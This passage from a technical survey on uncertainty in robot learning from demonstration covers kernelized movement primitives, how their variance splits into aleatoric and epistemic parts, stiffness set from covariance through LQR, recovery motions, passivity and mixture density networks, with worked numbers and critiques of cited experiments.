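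The proof needs a kernel that goes to zero as the distance between inputs grows. The Matérn kernels, a common and less smooth family, also meet this condition. A periodic kernel, which Silvério and colleagues consider for rhythmic motions, would not meet it, because the variance would drop again one period away from the data.

The mean also tends to zero as c does. Knauer, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive incremental learning of generalizable skills with local trajectory modulation*, note this for their robot, where zero is the origin of the coordinate system. A controller that followed the mean and ignored the covariance would steer towards that arbitrary point.

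### A single reference point

With one reference point, N = 1 and σ_f² = 1, the formula is short enough to work by hand. Let s² be the reference variance, λ the value of λ₂, and k the kernel value between x and the reference input. Then

variance(x) = (1/λ) [1 − k²/(1 + λs²)]

At the reference input, k is 1 and the variance is s²/(1 + λs²), which is close to s² when λs² is small. Far from that input, k is 0 and the variance is 1/λ. If the demonstrations have a standard deviation of 0.10 m (s² = 0.01 m²) and λ = 0.1, the variance is about 0.01 at the reference input and 10 far from it.

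The table adds the distances in between and a second case in which the demonstrations vary more. It uses the same kernel as the earlier GP example (length-scale 0.1 m).

| Distance from the reference input | Variance if s² = 0.01 | Variance if s² = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.010 | 0.109 |
| 0.01 m | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| 0.1 m | 6.32 | 6.36 |
| 0.2 m | 9.82 | 9.82 |
| 0.3 m | 10.00 | 10.00 |

At the reference input, the variance depends on how much the demonstrators differed, as in GMR, while at 0.2 m it depends almost entirely on distance, as in a GP.

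With more reference points, the variance near the data also depends on how the points are spaced. If all N points share one input and the same variance s², the formula gives N s²/(N + λs²), which is again about s². If 500 points form ten widely separated groups of 50, with each group at a single input, it gives about 10 s², because the factor N scales the variance up for all 500 points when only the 50 nearby ones have reduced it. Knauer and colleagues replace N/λ₂ with a separate scale α and set both α and λ₂ to 1, so the same ten groups would give about s²/50. KMP's covariance is therefore more reliable for comparing how much different parts of a movement vary than for measuring that variation in centimetres.

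Silvério and colleagues compared KMP, GMR and a GP on artificial data with one input and one output. They fitted a mixture of four Gaussians to the data and computed GMR from it. For KMP, they took 750 reference points from the same mixture and set λ₁ to 5, λ₂ to 750 and l to 0.01. They gave the GP the same l and a noise variance of 0.01. All three methods recovered the general trend of the data. KMP's variance resembled GMR's where there were data and the GP's where there were none.

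This result illustrates the theory but is weak evidence that the method is well calibrated, because it consists of one plotted dataset with no score for how well the predicted spread matched new data. The settings also guaranteed part of the match. With N and λ₂ both at 750 and σ_f² at 1, the predicted variance far from the data tends to 1, as it does for a GP with the same kernel.

### Telling the two kinds apart

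In the table above, the variance is 0.109 both at 0.01 m from a point where the demonstrators agreed and exactly at a point where they differed. A robot that receives only this number can't tell whether it has left the demonstrated region or reached a part of the task where precision does not matter.

Silvério and colleagues acknowledge that KMP predicts one matrix and does not explicitly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. They suggest comparing this matrix with its known limit far from the data, for example through the determinant or the size of their difference. Another option is to lower λ₂ or raise N until the limit is orders of magnitude above any spread that people could produce within the robot's workspace. Either approach can be used to detect an input far from all the data, but neither clearly distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty at intermediate distances, where both contribute.

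Lowering λ₂ also makes the variance cross a fixed alarm threshold closer to the demonstration. In the one-point example, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the far limit from 10 to 1,000 and leaves the variance at the reference input at about 0.01. But 0.01 m away, the variance rises from 0.109 to about 10, so a threshold that was previously crossed only in unfamiliar territory would now be crossed a centimetre from the demonstration.

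Knauer and colleagues split the covariance algebraically instead. Leaving out the overall scale α, their decomposition is

epistemic term = k(x, x) − cᵀ K⁻¹ c

aleatoric term = cᵀ (K + K(λ₂Σ)⁻¹K)⁻¹ c

Setting Σ = 0 in the KMP formula gives the epistemic term, which equals the variance of a GP with noise-free observations. Subtracting this term from the full formula leaves cᵀ [K⁻¹ − (K + λ₂Σ)⁻¹] c. The Woodbury identity turns the bracket into (K + K(λ₂Σ)⁻¹K)⁻¹, so the two terms add up exactly to the original covariance whenever the inverses exist. This split follows *Active Learning of Bayesian Probabilistic Movement Primitives* (Kulak, Girgin and colleagues, 2021).

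In the one-point example, the epistemic term is (1 − k²)/λ and the aleatoric term is k²s²/(1 + λs²). These terms distinguish the two entries that are equal in the table.

| Situation | Epistemic term | Aleatoric term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m from a point where demonstrators agreed (s² = 0.01) | 0.0995 | 0.0099 | 0.109 |
| At a point where demonstrators varied (s² = 0.11) | 0 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

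A robot can compute both terms from the same kernel values, which answers the objection that KMP offers only one matrix. The aleatoric term falls with distance, from 0.0100 at the reference input to 0.0037 at 0.1 m and 0.0002 at 0.2 m. A low value away from the reference input means only that the demonstrations no longer give any information about the spread there, not that people would agree more closely.

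The relative size of the two terms also depends on λ, which an engineer chooses. For the same demonstrations, kernel and query, 0.01 m from the consistent reference point, the epistemic share of the variance is 91% when λ = 0.1, 50% when λ = 1 and 10% when λ = 10. The decomposition is algebraically exact, but whether the uncertainty is "mostly epistemic" depends partly on the chosen λ.

This dependence arises because KMP has no separate term for the demonstrators' spread. Instead, it rescales the whole bracketed expression so that the part due to noisy observations resembles that spread, which also rescales the part due to distance. A heteroscedastic GP has almost the same expression, but there all of it represents epistemic uncertainty, and the model adds the demonstrators' spread separately, as r(x).

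### How many demonstrations stand behind a reference point

The epistemic term is zero at every reference input, however few demonstrations produced the reference. KMP treats the reference means and covariances as exact, so three demonstrations give the same prediction as three hundred if they produce the same reference trajectory.

KMP uses GMR's estimates of spread, which are unreliable when there are only a handful of demonstrations. In the one-point example, KMP would pass on a wrong variance almost unchanged and add no epistemic uncertainty. A heteroscedastic GP with known noise does better in one respect, because its uncertainty about the mean shrinks only gradually as people repeat a noisy demonstration.

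Girgin, Pignat and colleagues (2020), in *Active Improvement of Control Policies with Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model*, bring in the amount of data by placing prior distributions on the means and covariances of the mixture itself. Each component's prediction is then a t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, whose degrees of freedom ν grow with the number of data points the component explains. For a single input, the spread splits into

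aleatoric part = L ν/(ν + 1)

epistemic part = L D²/(ν + 1)

where L is the component's spread around its straight-line prediction and D is the distance of the input from the component's centre, measured roughly in standard deviations. Ten standard deviations away, the epistemic part is 10 L if ν = 9 but only 0.1 L if ν = 999.

The Bayesian mixture's uncertainty therefore depends on the amount of data, unlike KMP's, but it can rise only slightly far from the data. The problem is worse for recorded movements, because five demonstrations with 200 recorded moments each count as 1,000 points even though they reflect only five people's choices. KMP's uncertainty rises far from the data regardless of how much data there is. A robot that learns from few demonstrations would benefit from an uncertainty estimate that both reflects the amount of data and rises clearly far from it.

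KMP also inherits GMR's problem with the box that demonstrators pass on either side, because the reference keeps only a large variance and a mean that lies between the two routes. The decomposition correctly labels this variance aleatoric, but the predicted path still runs into the box.

### When a low variance is an instruction

Engineers and users can also change the reference directly. To make the robot pass through a new point, called a via-point, they add it to the reference with a very small covariance. If an existing reference point is close by, Huang and colleagues replace it with the new one, because two conflicting points with small covariances would pull the path to a compromise between them. *MOMO* (2026), a system that lets people adjust a robot's skills by touch, speech or a graphical interface, still uses this mechanism.

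A via-point moves the predicted mean and lowers the predicted covariance. Knauer and colleagues give their via-points a variance of 10⁻⁸, which is a standard deviation of 0.1 mm if the output is in metres. KMP then predicts almost no variance at a via-point's input, even if nobody has demonstrated anything there. This is reasonable if the user knows where the robot should go, but the low variance comes from the user's instruction rather than from agreement between demonstrators, so a mistaken correction gets the same low variance as a good one.

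*A Non-parametric Skill Representation with Soft Null Space Projectors for Fast Generalization* (2022) offers a gentler alternative that adjusts the path only as far as the learned movement allows. Mühlbauer and colleagues use both kinds of adjustment in one task and report that the gentler kind preserves the learned covariance, so a user has to push harder where the demonstrations were consistent.

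### Orientations, faster updates and missing segments

The original KMP treats its outputs as ordinary numbers, which fails for orientations. A gripper turned 179° clockwise and one turned 179° anticlockwise differ by only 2°, yet the average of +179 and −179 is 0, which points the gripper the opposite way. An earlier extension mapped all rotations onto one flat space around a single orientation, but this also fails for rotations far from that orientation. Mühlbauer and colleagues measure differences along the curved space of rotations and express each reference covariance in a flat space around its own mean.

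One test used an artificial path along which the orientation turned through a full circle, with 50 reference poses (a pose is a position plus an orientation). The average rotation error was 0.9° for the new version and 15° for the single-flat-space KMP, while position errors were about 2.5 mm for both. GMR adapted to curved spaces did equally well on rotation, as expected, since it supplies KMP's reference. KMP adds the rise in variance away from the data. In a second test, a robot had to insert a ring into a measuring station. The original KMP failed once the demonstrations included a station turned by 90°, but the new version succeeded at all the tested angles, including 180°, which was absent from the demonstrations.

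Large variances are hard to interpret on a curved space such as the space of orientations, where an angle cannot be off by more than half a turn. Mühlbauer and colleagues note that their version of the Gaussian is well defined only for sufficiently small covariances. A controller can still use a very high variance as a warning signal, but not as a literal spread of orientations.

The same work makes it faster to change the reference. The original method inverts a matrix with a row for every output of every reference point, so 100 poses with six dimensions each need a 600 × 600 matrix, and each new via-point requires a new inversion. Mühlbauer and colleagues store the matrix as the product of a triangular matrix and its transpose (a Cholesky factorisation) and extend the triangular matrix when points are added. Adding three poses to a 100-pose trajectory took 2.64 ms instead of 37.20 ms, and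 removing them took 1.27 ms instead of 34.51 ms. Both methods produced the same trajectory. On the robot, a complete update took under 10 ms instead of 40 ms, so the trajectory could adapt during the movement when a person pulled the arm aside.

They also tested whether KMP's uncertainty rises where data is missing. They cut segments out of the demonstrations and compared its predictions with those of a Gaussian mixture on the same curved space. In the gaps, KMP's covariance increased, as the theory predicts, while the mixture predicted low uncertainty. This shows the effect in a robot task as well as on an artificial curve. However, the comparison is a plot of one task, without figures for how often the increase would detect an actual mistake.

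The test also works only if the reference trajectory has no points in the gaps between recordings. GMR produces a mean and a covariance for any input, including one inside a gap. If an engineer spaces the reference inputs evenly across the whole movement without checking for gaps, KMP treats GMR's overconfident predictions there as data, and its epistemic term is zero where it should be high. Drawing inputs from the mixture is safer, but a broad Gaussian can span a gap and still place inputs inside it.

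### Inputs and settings

KMP works best when a few numbers describe the situation. Mühlbauer and colleagues demonstrate it with up to six dimensions and say that images would need preprocessing, for example to extract an object's pose. Even a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels contains 30,000 numbers, and the distance between two images is a poor measure of whether the robot should act differently, because a shadow can change thousands of pixels without changing the task. If preprocessing reduces the image to an object's pose, KMP can detect an unfamiliar pose but not an unfamiliar object, because it receives only the pose.

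Engineers also have to choose the number of Gaussians, the number and placement of reference points, the kernel and its length-scale, and the constants λ₁, λ₂ and, in later versions, α. Knauer and colleagues chose theirs empirically and report the ranges they tried, including 7 to 40 Gaussians and length-scales from 0.1 to 0.7. On curved spaces, the kernel is no longer mathematically valid if the length-scale is too large. Mühlbauer and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.63 for the squared-exponential kernel on rotations.

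These choices determine when a robot's situation counts as unfamiliar. The far limit was 1 in Silvério and colleagues' artificial test and 500 in their handover task, purely because N and λ₂ differed. A variance threshold tuned for one task therefore can't be reused for another without checking these settings. Fitting the length-scale to the demonstrations does not solve this problem either. Knauer and colleagues point out that engineers usually optimise kernel settings for the training data, but those settings also determine how fast epistemic uncertainty rises where there is no data.

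## Turning uncertainty into stiffness and recovery motions

A robot can use a predicted covariance without separating it into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The most common use is to set the arm's stiffness, so that the arm resists a push where the variance is low and gives way where it is high.

Most of these methods rely on impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper joined its hand to the target:

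force = K (x̂ − x) + D (v̂ − v)

Here x̂ and v̂ are the target position and velocity, x and v are the actual ones, K is the stiffness and D is the damping. If someone pushes the hand with a force of 5 newtons, it moves 5 mm when the stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and half a metre when the stiffness is 10. Damping resists differences between the target and actual velocities, which keeps the arm from bouncing. For motion in several directions, K and D are matrices, so an arm can be stiff vertically and soft sideways.

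### From a variance to a stiffness

Engineers can choose K by hand, or derive it from the covariance with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR). This standard method from control theory finds the feedback rule with the lowest total cost, given a price for errors and a price for effort. For one axis, the cost is

∫ (e²/σ² + r u²) dt

where e is the distance from the target, σ is the predicted standard deviation, u is the force and r is the price of effort. Dividing by σ² makes an error expensive where the prediction is precise. An error of 5 cm costs 25 units if σ is 1 cm, but only 0.25 if σ is 10 cm.

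Silvério and colleagues, in their 2019 paper, treat the robot's hand as a mass of 1 kg, so that force equals acceleration. If e changes at rate v, the lowest cost still to come has the form a e² + 2b e v + c v². The Riccati equation, which the best feedback rule must satisfy, then gives three conditions:

b² = r/σ², c² = 2rb, a = bc/r

The best force is −(b/r) e − (c/r) v. The stiffness is therefore K = b/r = 1/(σ√r), and the damping is D = c/r = √(2K). The table uses r = 0.01, the value in the 2019 experiments. Its last row uses a variance of 500, the limit KMP approached far from the demonstrations in the handover task.

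| Standard deviation | Stiffness (N/m) | Damping (N·s/m) | Shift under a 5 N push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 m | 1,000 | 45 | 0.5 cm |
| 0.1 m | 100 | 14 | 5 cm |
| 1 m | 10 | 4.5 | 50 cm |
| 22 m | 0.45 | 0.95 | 11 m |

Stiffness is inversely proportional to the standard deviation, so the variance has to rise a hundredfold to make the arm ten times softer. The penalty r scales the stiffness in every row equally. With r = 1, each stiffness would be ten times lower. The demonstrations therefore determine how stiff one part of a movement is relative to another, while an engineer sets the overall level by choosing r.

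A full covariance matrix gives each direction its own stiffness. In the earlier example of two correlated outputs, the standard deviation was about 0.07 m along one diagonal and 0.016 m along the other. The same formula gives about 145 N/m along the first diagonal and 630 N/m along the second.

If the policy's input is time, the robot can compute all future targets and covariances in advance. It can then work backwards from the end of the movement and stiffen before a precise phase begins. A robot that follows a person's hand can't do this, because the hand's future positions are unknown. Silvério and colleagues therefore compute the gains as if the current target would stay the same forever, and repeat the calculation at every step.

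The formula sets no upper limit on stiffness. A via-point with a variance of 10⁻⁸ would give 100,000 N/m, and *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Dynamic-, Trajectory- and Vision-based Virtual Fixtures* warns that stiffness taken directly from an inverse covariance can be too high to keep a real robot stable. The framework instead gives each direction a stiffness between zero and a fixed maximum. In one bottle-carrying task, the settings for straight-line motion give the full 300 N/m when the standard deviation is below about 4.5 cm and zero when it is above 10 cm.

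### Carrying a bag, receiving a roller, painting a board

An early version of this approach used only epistemic uncertainty. Silvério, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *An Uncertainty-Aware Minimal Intervention Control Strategy Learned from Demonstrations*, recorded one demonstration of a person and a robot lifting a bag from the floor onto a table. A Gaussian process predicted the robot's position and velocity from the position of the person's hand, and the variance of its predictions determined how heavily the controller penalized errors.

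With no spread to show which directions mattered, the researchers used speed instead, lowering the penalty on effort in directions where the demonstrator had moved fast. At equal variance, their settings would make a direction demonstrated at 0.5 m/s about 50 times stiffer than one with no movement. In a simulation, they pushed the hand with 50 N in all three directions at once. The push barely changed the hand's vertical position during the lift, and later barely changed its position along the direction of the table.

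They then moved the simulated human hand 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 m away from the demonstration. The robot's stiffness and damping fell at each step. A controller that used a Gaussian mixture, fitted to this demonstration and four more, stayed stiff at all three distances because the mixture was overconfident. The researchers acknowledge that the speed rule may make the robot too soft in a direction where the demonstrator moved slowly but precisely.

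In the 2019 experiments, Silvério and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a KMP so that spread between demonstrations could also affect the stiffness. In seven handover demonstrations, people guided the arm from different starting places to one place where a user handed it a paint roller. The paths converged, so the stiffness rose during the movement. The user could easily move the arm aside at the start, and at the end it was firm enough for the user to insert the roller. They also queried the model up to 1 m from the demonstrated region. The stiffness fell towards zero with distance, more slowly when they chose a longer length-scale.

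A second KMP learned painting strokes from five demonstrations. To perform the whole task, the robot combined the forces from the two KMPs with inverse-covariance weights, as in the cocktail task:

u = (∑ₚ Σₚ⁻¹)⁻¹ ∑ₚ Σₚ⁻¹ uₚ

where uₚ is the force from controller p and Σₚ is its predicted covariance. If the handover model has a variance of 0.01 and the painting model has a variance of 500, the handover force gets more than 99.99% of the weight.

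Between the two places, both variances were near 500, and the arm went limp because each controller had lowered its own stiffness to about 0.45 N/m, by the formula above. The weights alone cannot produce this effect, because they always add up to one, like the responsibilities in GMR, so two equally uncertain controllers get half the weight each. The low stiffness also makes KMP's default target, the coordinate origin, fairly harmless here, since the pull on an arm 1 m away is less than half a newton.

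The experiment shows that the mechanism works on a real arm. Silvério and colleagues describe the limp robot as safe to interact with, but they report one run of about two minutes and did not measure forces on a person or compare accident rates.

### Freedom where the demonstrators varied

In the handover, the robot was soft at the start because the demonstrations varied, not because data was missing. Mühlbauer and colleagues isolated this effect in a bottle task. They recorded three demonstrations of grasping a bottle from different sides and three of placing it at a fixed location. They described the grasp in cylindrical coordinates centred on the bottle, so the differences in approach appeared as a large spread in one coordinate, the angle. The robot had low stiffness around that angle, so a person could approach from any side. It guided the person more firmly during placement, where the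 demonstrations agreed.

Both models made predictions close to their data, so epistemic uncertainty was low throughout and aleatoric uncertainty determined the guidance. The choice of coordinates matters because in x and y the same approaches would vary along both axes, and softening both would also let the gripper drift away from the bottle.

Covariance can also set the weight of each guide when several act on one arm. Six expert users tested the weighting formula in *A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Dynamic-, Trajectory- and Vision-based Virtual Fixtures* against a baseline that added all the guiding forces. When they moved test tubes between two holders, the average force was 15.3 N with the weighting and 19.7 N without it, and every attempt succeeded. When they dropped bottles into a crate, the average force was 6.2 N with the weighting and 10.8 N without it, and 21 of 24 attempts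 succeeded with the weighting, compared with 17 of 24 without it.

The force is lower partly because the weighting averages forces that the baseline adds up. The success rates are more informative, and users had more practice by the time they tried the bottle baseline, which should have favoured it. But six people are too few to estimate the size of the benefit.

### Corrections to the target or the stiffness

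When a person demonstrates a task by guiding a robot's arm, the recording captures where the arm went but not how hard it should push. *ILoSA* (Franzese, Mészáros and colleagues, 2021) lets people add this information afterwards. It uses Gaussian processes to predict, from the position of the robot's hand, how far ahead the target should lie and how stiff the arm should be. The stiffness starts at a standard value, and a person adjusts the behaviour with a 3D mouse while the robot moves.

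A correction first moves the target further away, which increases the spring force. Once the target reaches a maximum distance, the system turns any further correction into stiffness. Suppose the stiffness is 500 N/m, the limit is 4 cm and a correction would put the target 6 cm away. The target stops at 4 cm and the stiffness rises to 750 N/m, which gives the same 30 N. The limit also keeps the arm slower if contact ends suddenly. When Franzese and colleagues removed a box that the robot was pushing, the arm's peak speed was less than half what it was when the force came only from the distance to the target.

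The variance of the Gaussian process has two roles in this scheme. If it is high where a correction arrives, the system stores the correction as new data, and if it is low, the system adjusts the existing data nearby. The variance also reduces the stiffness once it exceeds a chosen fraction θ of its maximum:

K → K (1 − s)/(1 − θ)

where s is the variance divided by its maximum. With θ = 0.8, for example, the arm keeps half its stiffness at s = 0.9 and none at s = 1.

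Fifteen people without expertise in the system used it to teach a robot to insert a plug. All of them succeeded. They took about a minute and a half on average, including 4.7 seconds giving corrections. The robot never left the demonstrated region, so the trials show that the corrections are easy to use but do not test the loss of stiffness.

### Leading the robot back to familiar poses

A soft arm is easy to push away from its path, and a policy learned from demonstrations may have nothing useful to offer once it has left. Franzese and colleagues therefore add a force that pushes the arm in the direction in which the variance falls fastest:

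force = −α ∇(variance)

where ∇ denotes the slope and α sets the strength of the force, up to a safe maximum. In a test, they applied random pushes averaging 10 N along each axis while the robot pulled out a plug and moved to a goal. The average distance from the goal at the end was 0.337 m without this force and 0.033 m with it. Without it, the robot strayed too far to get near the goal in three of five trials.

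The force has a limited range because the variance levels off far from the data. For the earlier Gaussian process with one recorded point and a length-scale of 0.1 m, the force peaks about 0.07 m from that point. At 0.2 m it has dropped to about 9% of the peak, and at 0.3 m to less than 0.1%. The stiffness is also close to zero there, so the robot stops and stays soft. Franzese and colleagues suggest that people can read this as a request to teach the robot or move it back.

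A stabilising policy works at any distance from the demonstrations. The virtual-fixtures framework pairs one with learned policies that predict a velocity from the robot's current pose. Far from the demonstrations, these learned policies predict zero velocity, so on their own they would leave the robot standing still. The stabilising policy always moves the robot towards the nearest demonstrated pose at a fixed speed, and its covariance is fixed. The robot combines the two policies using inverse-covariance weights, so the learned policy has more influence near the data, where its covariance is smaller. KMP's covariance rises with distance from the data, which shifts the weight to the stabilising policy.

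The researchers saw such a recovery on a parabolic flight, in which an aircraft produces short periods of weightlessness. In one of six runs, the robot started to circle a ring before weightlessness began and drifted off its path, and the stabilising policy brought it back. They note that the policy does not guarantee convergence. It also heads straight for the nearest known pose, so it does not avoid obstacles on the way.

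Engineers must choose a fixed covariance that is larger than the learned covariance inside the demonstrated region and smaller than it outside. In a docking task, a poor choice of covariance and speed meant that the stabilising policy still produced forces when only the other guides should have been active, although the docking succeeded. Large aleatoric uncertainty makes the choice harder. Where the demonstrations varied widely, the learned covariance may exceed the fixed one, and the robot will then make a recovery motion even though it is still inside the demonstrated region.

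### Separate uncertainty for each direction

A stabilising policy can also stop a task that should continue. When people twisted the robot's hand during tests of the framework, the learned policy's epistemic uncertainty rose in every direction. The stabilising policy took over and corrected the twist, but it didn't move the hand forward, so the task halted. The researchers worked around this by using one policy for position and another for rotation.

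This happens because the separable kernel gives every output the same epistemic uncertainty. Mühlbauer and colleagues replace it with a diagonal kernel. For each direction, they multiply a kernel of the overall distance by a second kernel that depends only on the displacement in that direction. The method requires inputs and outputs with matching directions, such as a pose and its velocity.

For example, suppose the robot is 0.3 m to the side of a single, noise-free reference point and should be moving forward. The length-scales, taken from a two-dimensional example by Mühlbauer and colleagues, are 0.3 m for the separable kernel and, for the diagonal kernel, 0.6 m overall and 0.3 m per direction. The last column assumes that the stabilising policy has a variance of 0.1 and points straight sideways.

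| Kernel | Forward variance | Sideways variance | Share of learned forward speed that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separable | 0.63 | 0.63 | 14% |
| Diagonal | 0.22 | 0.71 | 31% |

The diagonal kernel assigns most of the uncertainty to the direction in which the robot is out of place. The robot therefore keeps more than twice as much of its forward speed while it returns to the path.

The researchers used four demonstrations to teach a policy to carry a ring between two places with a real arm. They started the robot mid-movement with its hand turned 0.7 radians (about 40°) around the vertical axis. The stabilising policy corrected the rotation similarly with either kernel, but the robot accelerated sooner in the main direction of travel with the diagonal kernel. This demonstrates the idea directly, though the published comparison covers one perturbation of one task and gives no success rate.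 The diagonal kernel still raises the forward uncertainty when the overall displacement is large, so a badly displaced robot will stop moving forward and return first.

### One response to two kinds of uncertainty

If a robot's stiffness depends on the total covariance, it falls as either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty rises, but only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant demonstrations, is a reason to stop, go back or get help.

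*A Unified Framework for Probabilistic Dynamic-, Trajectory- and Vision-based Virtual Fixtures* argues for responding to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the same way, with strong guidance only when both are low. This makes sense while a person is holding the arm, because a robot with high uncertainty of either kind has little reason to overrule that person. It makes less sense for a robot working alone, which has to decide whether to continue.

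Splitting KMP's covariance, as in the previous section, is one way to avoid this problem. In one example, the total variance was 0.109 both near a point where demonstrators agreed and at a point where they varied. With r = 0.01, the total covariance gives a stiffness of about 30 N/m in both places, while the aleatoric term alone gives about 100 N/m in the first and 30 N/m in the second. An engineer could set the stiffness from the aleatoric term and use the epistemic term to slow the robot, activate the stabilising policy or decide when to call a person.

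Even if the two kinds of uncertainty could be separated perfectly, aleatoric uncertainty would not be a reliable sign that the robot may yield. If demonstrators' hands trembled near a narrow hole, the robot would be soft where the task needs precision. Conversely, as the 2018 paper points out, people may repeat a movement consistently in a direction where they would be happy for the robot to yield. At the box that demonstrators pass on either side, a spread of 0.10 m gives a stiffness of 100 N/m towards a target inside the box, so the arm still pushes against the box, though gently.

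### Loads, contact and wrong targets

Low stiffness can be dangerous when the robot is carrying something. If the controller does not account for the load, an extra 1 kg pulls the hand down by about 1 cm at 1,000 N/m, 10 cm at 100 N/m and almost 1 m at 10 N/m. Engineers can add the weight of a known load to the controller's gravity compensation, or set a minimum stiffness in the vertical direction only. However, limiting the sag to 2 cm under the same 1 kg load would take about 490 N/m, which is too stiff to yield much to a person pushing from above or below. The bag experiment does not resolve this problem, because the researchers deliberately used a light load and ignored its weight.

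An arm can also keep moving after its stiffness drops. In the 1 kg model without friction, a hand travelling at 0.5 m/s when its stiffness drops to 0.45 N/m coasts about 0.34 m past its target position. At 1,000 N/m it would overshoot by 7 mm. The LQR formula lowers damping along with stiffness, so a robot that must stop when it is uncertain needs a separate rule to keep damping high.

Low stiffness also doesn't correct a wrong target. In the same model, an arm settles at the same target at either stiffness, taking about 0.2 seconds at 1,000 N/m and 1.8 seconds at 10 N/m. Friction may stop a real arm before it gets there. The better remedy is to choose a model that defaults to a harmless prediction away from the data. ILoSA predicts the offset between the hand and its target, and this offset shrinks to zero away from the data, so the target ends up at the hand's current position. Similarly,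 a velocity policy defaults to standing still.

These remedies work only if the uncertainty rises when something is wrong. Sharma, Henke and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Compliant Robot Control with Failure Recovery for Object Press-Fitting*, tested ILoSA on pushing milk cartons into tight spaces in a small container. It succeeded in all 20 attempts from each of five starting positions. When they varied the goal, it failed all 20 attempts for two of the five goals. When they varied how the gripper held the carton, it failed all 20 attempts for four of the five grips, including every grip that differed from the demonstration.

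The cartons collided with their surroundings and the arm got stuck. ILoSA's variance depends on the position of the robot's hand, so it does not rise when a carton sits off-centre in the gripper. The arm's softness limited the force of the collision but could not free the carton.

Sharma and colleagues added a rule that detects when the robot has stopped short of its goal. They also added a classifier that uses force readings to tell whether the contact is on the left or right, and a fixed correction that moves the robot away from that side. The robot then succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at one of the two failed goals and all 20 at the other, and in at least 19 of 20 with every grip. This system handles only collisions on the left and right, but it shows that contact forces can reveal a failure that does not appear in the policy's variance.

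### Energy from a stiffening spring

Changing the stiffness can itself make a robot dangerous. A stretched spring stores ½ K e² of energy, where K is the stiffness and e is the distance between the hand and its target. If a person holds the hand 0.1 m from its target at 100 N/m, the spring stores 0.5 joules. If the stiffness then rises to 1,000 N/m, the motors raise the stored energy to 5 joules. When the person lets go, a 1 kg hand without damping would reach about 3.2 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

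A robot that lowers its stiffness when uncertainty is high can be risky when the uncertainty falls again. Suppose a user moves the limp arm aside between two tasks, then brings their own hand back into the region covered by the demonstrations. The variance drops, the stiffness jumps, and the arm springs towards a target that may be far from its current position.

Mühlbauer, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Variable Impedance For Shared Control*, prevent this by keeping the controller passive, so the system cannot gain more energy than the person or a moving target puts in. They let the stiffness rise only as fast as the damper removes energy. One of their two methods temporarily scales down the stretch of the whole spring, which preserves the balance between directions but can weaken a direction whose stiffness was not changing. The other slows the change in stiffness itself, which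 does not affect such directions but can temporarily alter the balance.

They tested both methods in ten repetitions of a task in which the arm turned, hit a hard surface and received a command to stiffen suddenly. Without protection, changes in stiffness added 1.75 joules on average. The two methods cut these averages to 0.016 and 0.015 joules, most of which the researchers attribute to sensor noise. An energy tank, an older method that stores the energy removed by damping and uses it later, added 1.17 joules in the same test. That comparison applies the new methods' stricter rule, under which stored energy does not count, but the tank also produced fast movements when the robot started up.

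The protection makes the arm slower to stiffen again. A motionless arm removes no energy through damping, so its stiffness cannot rise while its spring is stretched. In the test, the arm was pressing against the hard surface when the command arrived, and it stayed soft for about two seconds until it began to move. If a person is guiding the arm, their movement supplies the energy. A robot that has to start on its own needs a small energy allowance, which the researchers set at 0.2 joules, released at no more than 0.3 watts.

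## Uncertainty in neural-network policies

A policy that acts on camera images is usually a neural network, a function with millions or billions of adjustable weights. Kernel models such as KMP measure how unfamiliar an input is by its distance from the demonstrations, but this works poorly for raw images. A standard network has no such measure, so it outputs an action in the same form whether a kitchen is familiar or unlike any in its demonstrations.

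In principle, engineers could keep every setting of the weights that fits the demonstrations and measure how much the resulting actions differ. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that the exact calculation is intractable for large pretrained models because it requires integrating over all their weights. Researchers therefore approximate it with a few networks, or look for signs of uncertainty in a single network's output. They can also compute a kernel-based variance from a network's internal features instead of from the image.

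### Mixture density networks

An early approach was to let the network output a whole distribution. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Learning from Demonstration Using Mixture Density Networks with Sampling-Free Variance Modeling*, used a network that turns each input into the weights πₖ, means μₖ and variances σₖ² of ten Gaussians. Training adjusts the network so that this mixture gives the demonstrated actions a high probability. For a single output, the variance of the mixture is

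total variance = ∑ₖ πₖ σₖ² + ∑ₖ πₖ (μₖ − μ)²

where μ is the weighted average of the means. Choi and colleagues call the first term unexplained variance and read it as aleatoric. They call the second term explained variance and read it as epistemic.

The variance in GMR has the same two terms, and both are aleatoric. In the earlier example, where demonstrators go around a box on either side, the second term makes up 96% of the variance. Under Choi and colleagues' interpretation, that share would be epistemic, although a thousand more demonstrations would not change it.

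The problem appeared in their own tests, where they trained networks on an artificial function of two inputs and altered the data in one of three ways. They added noise of up to ±2 to the outputs in one quarter of the input space, removed all the data from that quarter, or mixed data from the function and its mirror image so that inputs had two valid outputs.

| Test | Unexplained variance (read as aleatoric) | Explained variance (read as epistemic) |
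|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | High | High or low |
| Missing data | High | High |
| Two valid outputs | Low | High |

The explained variance is high where data are missing, but also where data are plentiful and two answers are right. Elsewhere in the paper, Choi and colleagues say that a driver who could pass a car on either side has high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, which is the reverse of the last row. Noise and missing data can also produce the same pair of readings.

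In this test, the ten means moved apart where there were no data, although nothing in the training requires them to. The gap was clearer when the researchers penalised large weights more heavily.

The explained variance was still a useful warning of danger, whether or not missing data caused it to rise. Choi and colleagues simulated a car among recorded traffic from US Highway 101. A network chose the car's heading from its position in the lane and the distances to six nearby cars, and a cautious rule-based controller took over when the explained variance crossed a hand-tuned threshold. The car never crashed or left the track, whereas the same kind of network without this switch did so in 7.55% of runs and an ordinary network in 28.3%. Using the unexplained variance to trigger the switch also prevented collisions, but the car then almost never changed lanes.

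### Ensembles and dropout

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty more directly, from the variance of its members' mean predictions. Engineers usually start each neural network in the ensemble from different random weights and train it on the demonstrations in a different order.

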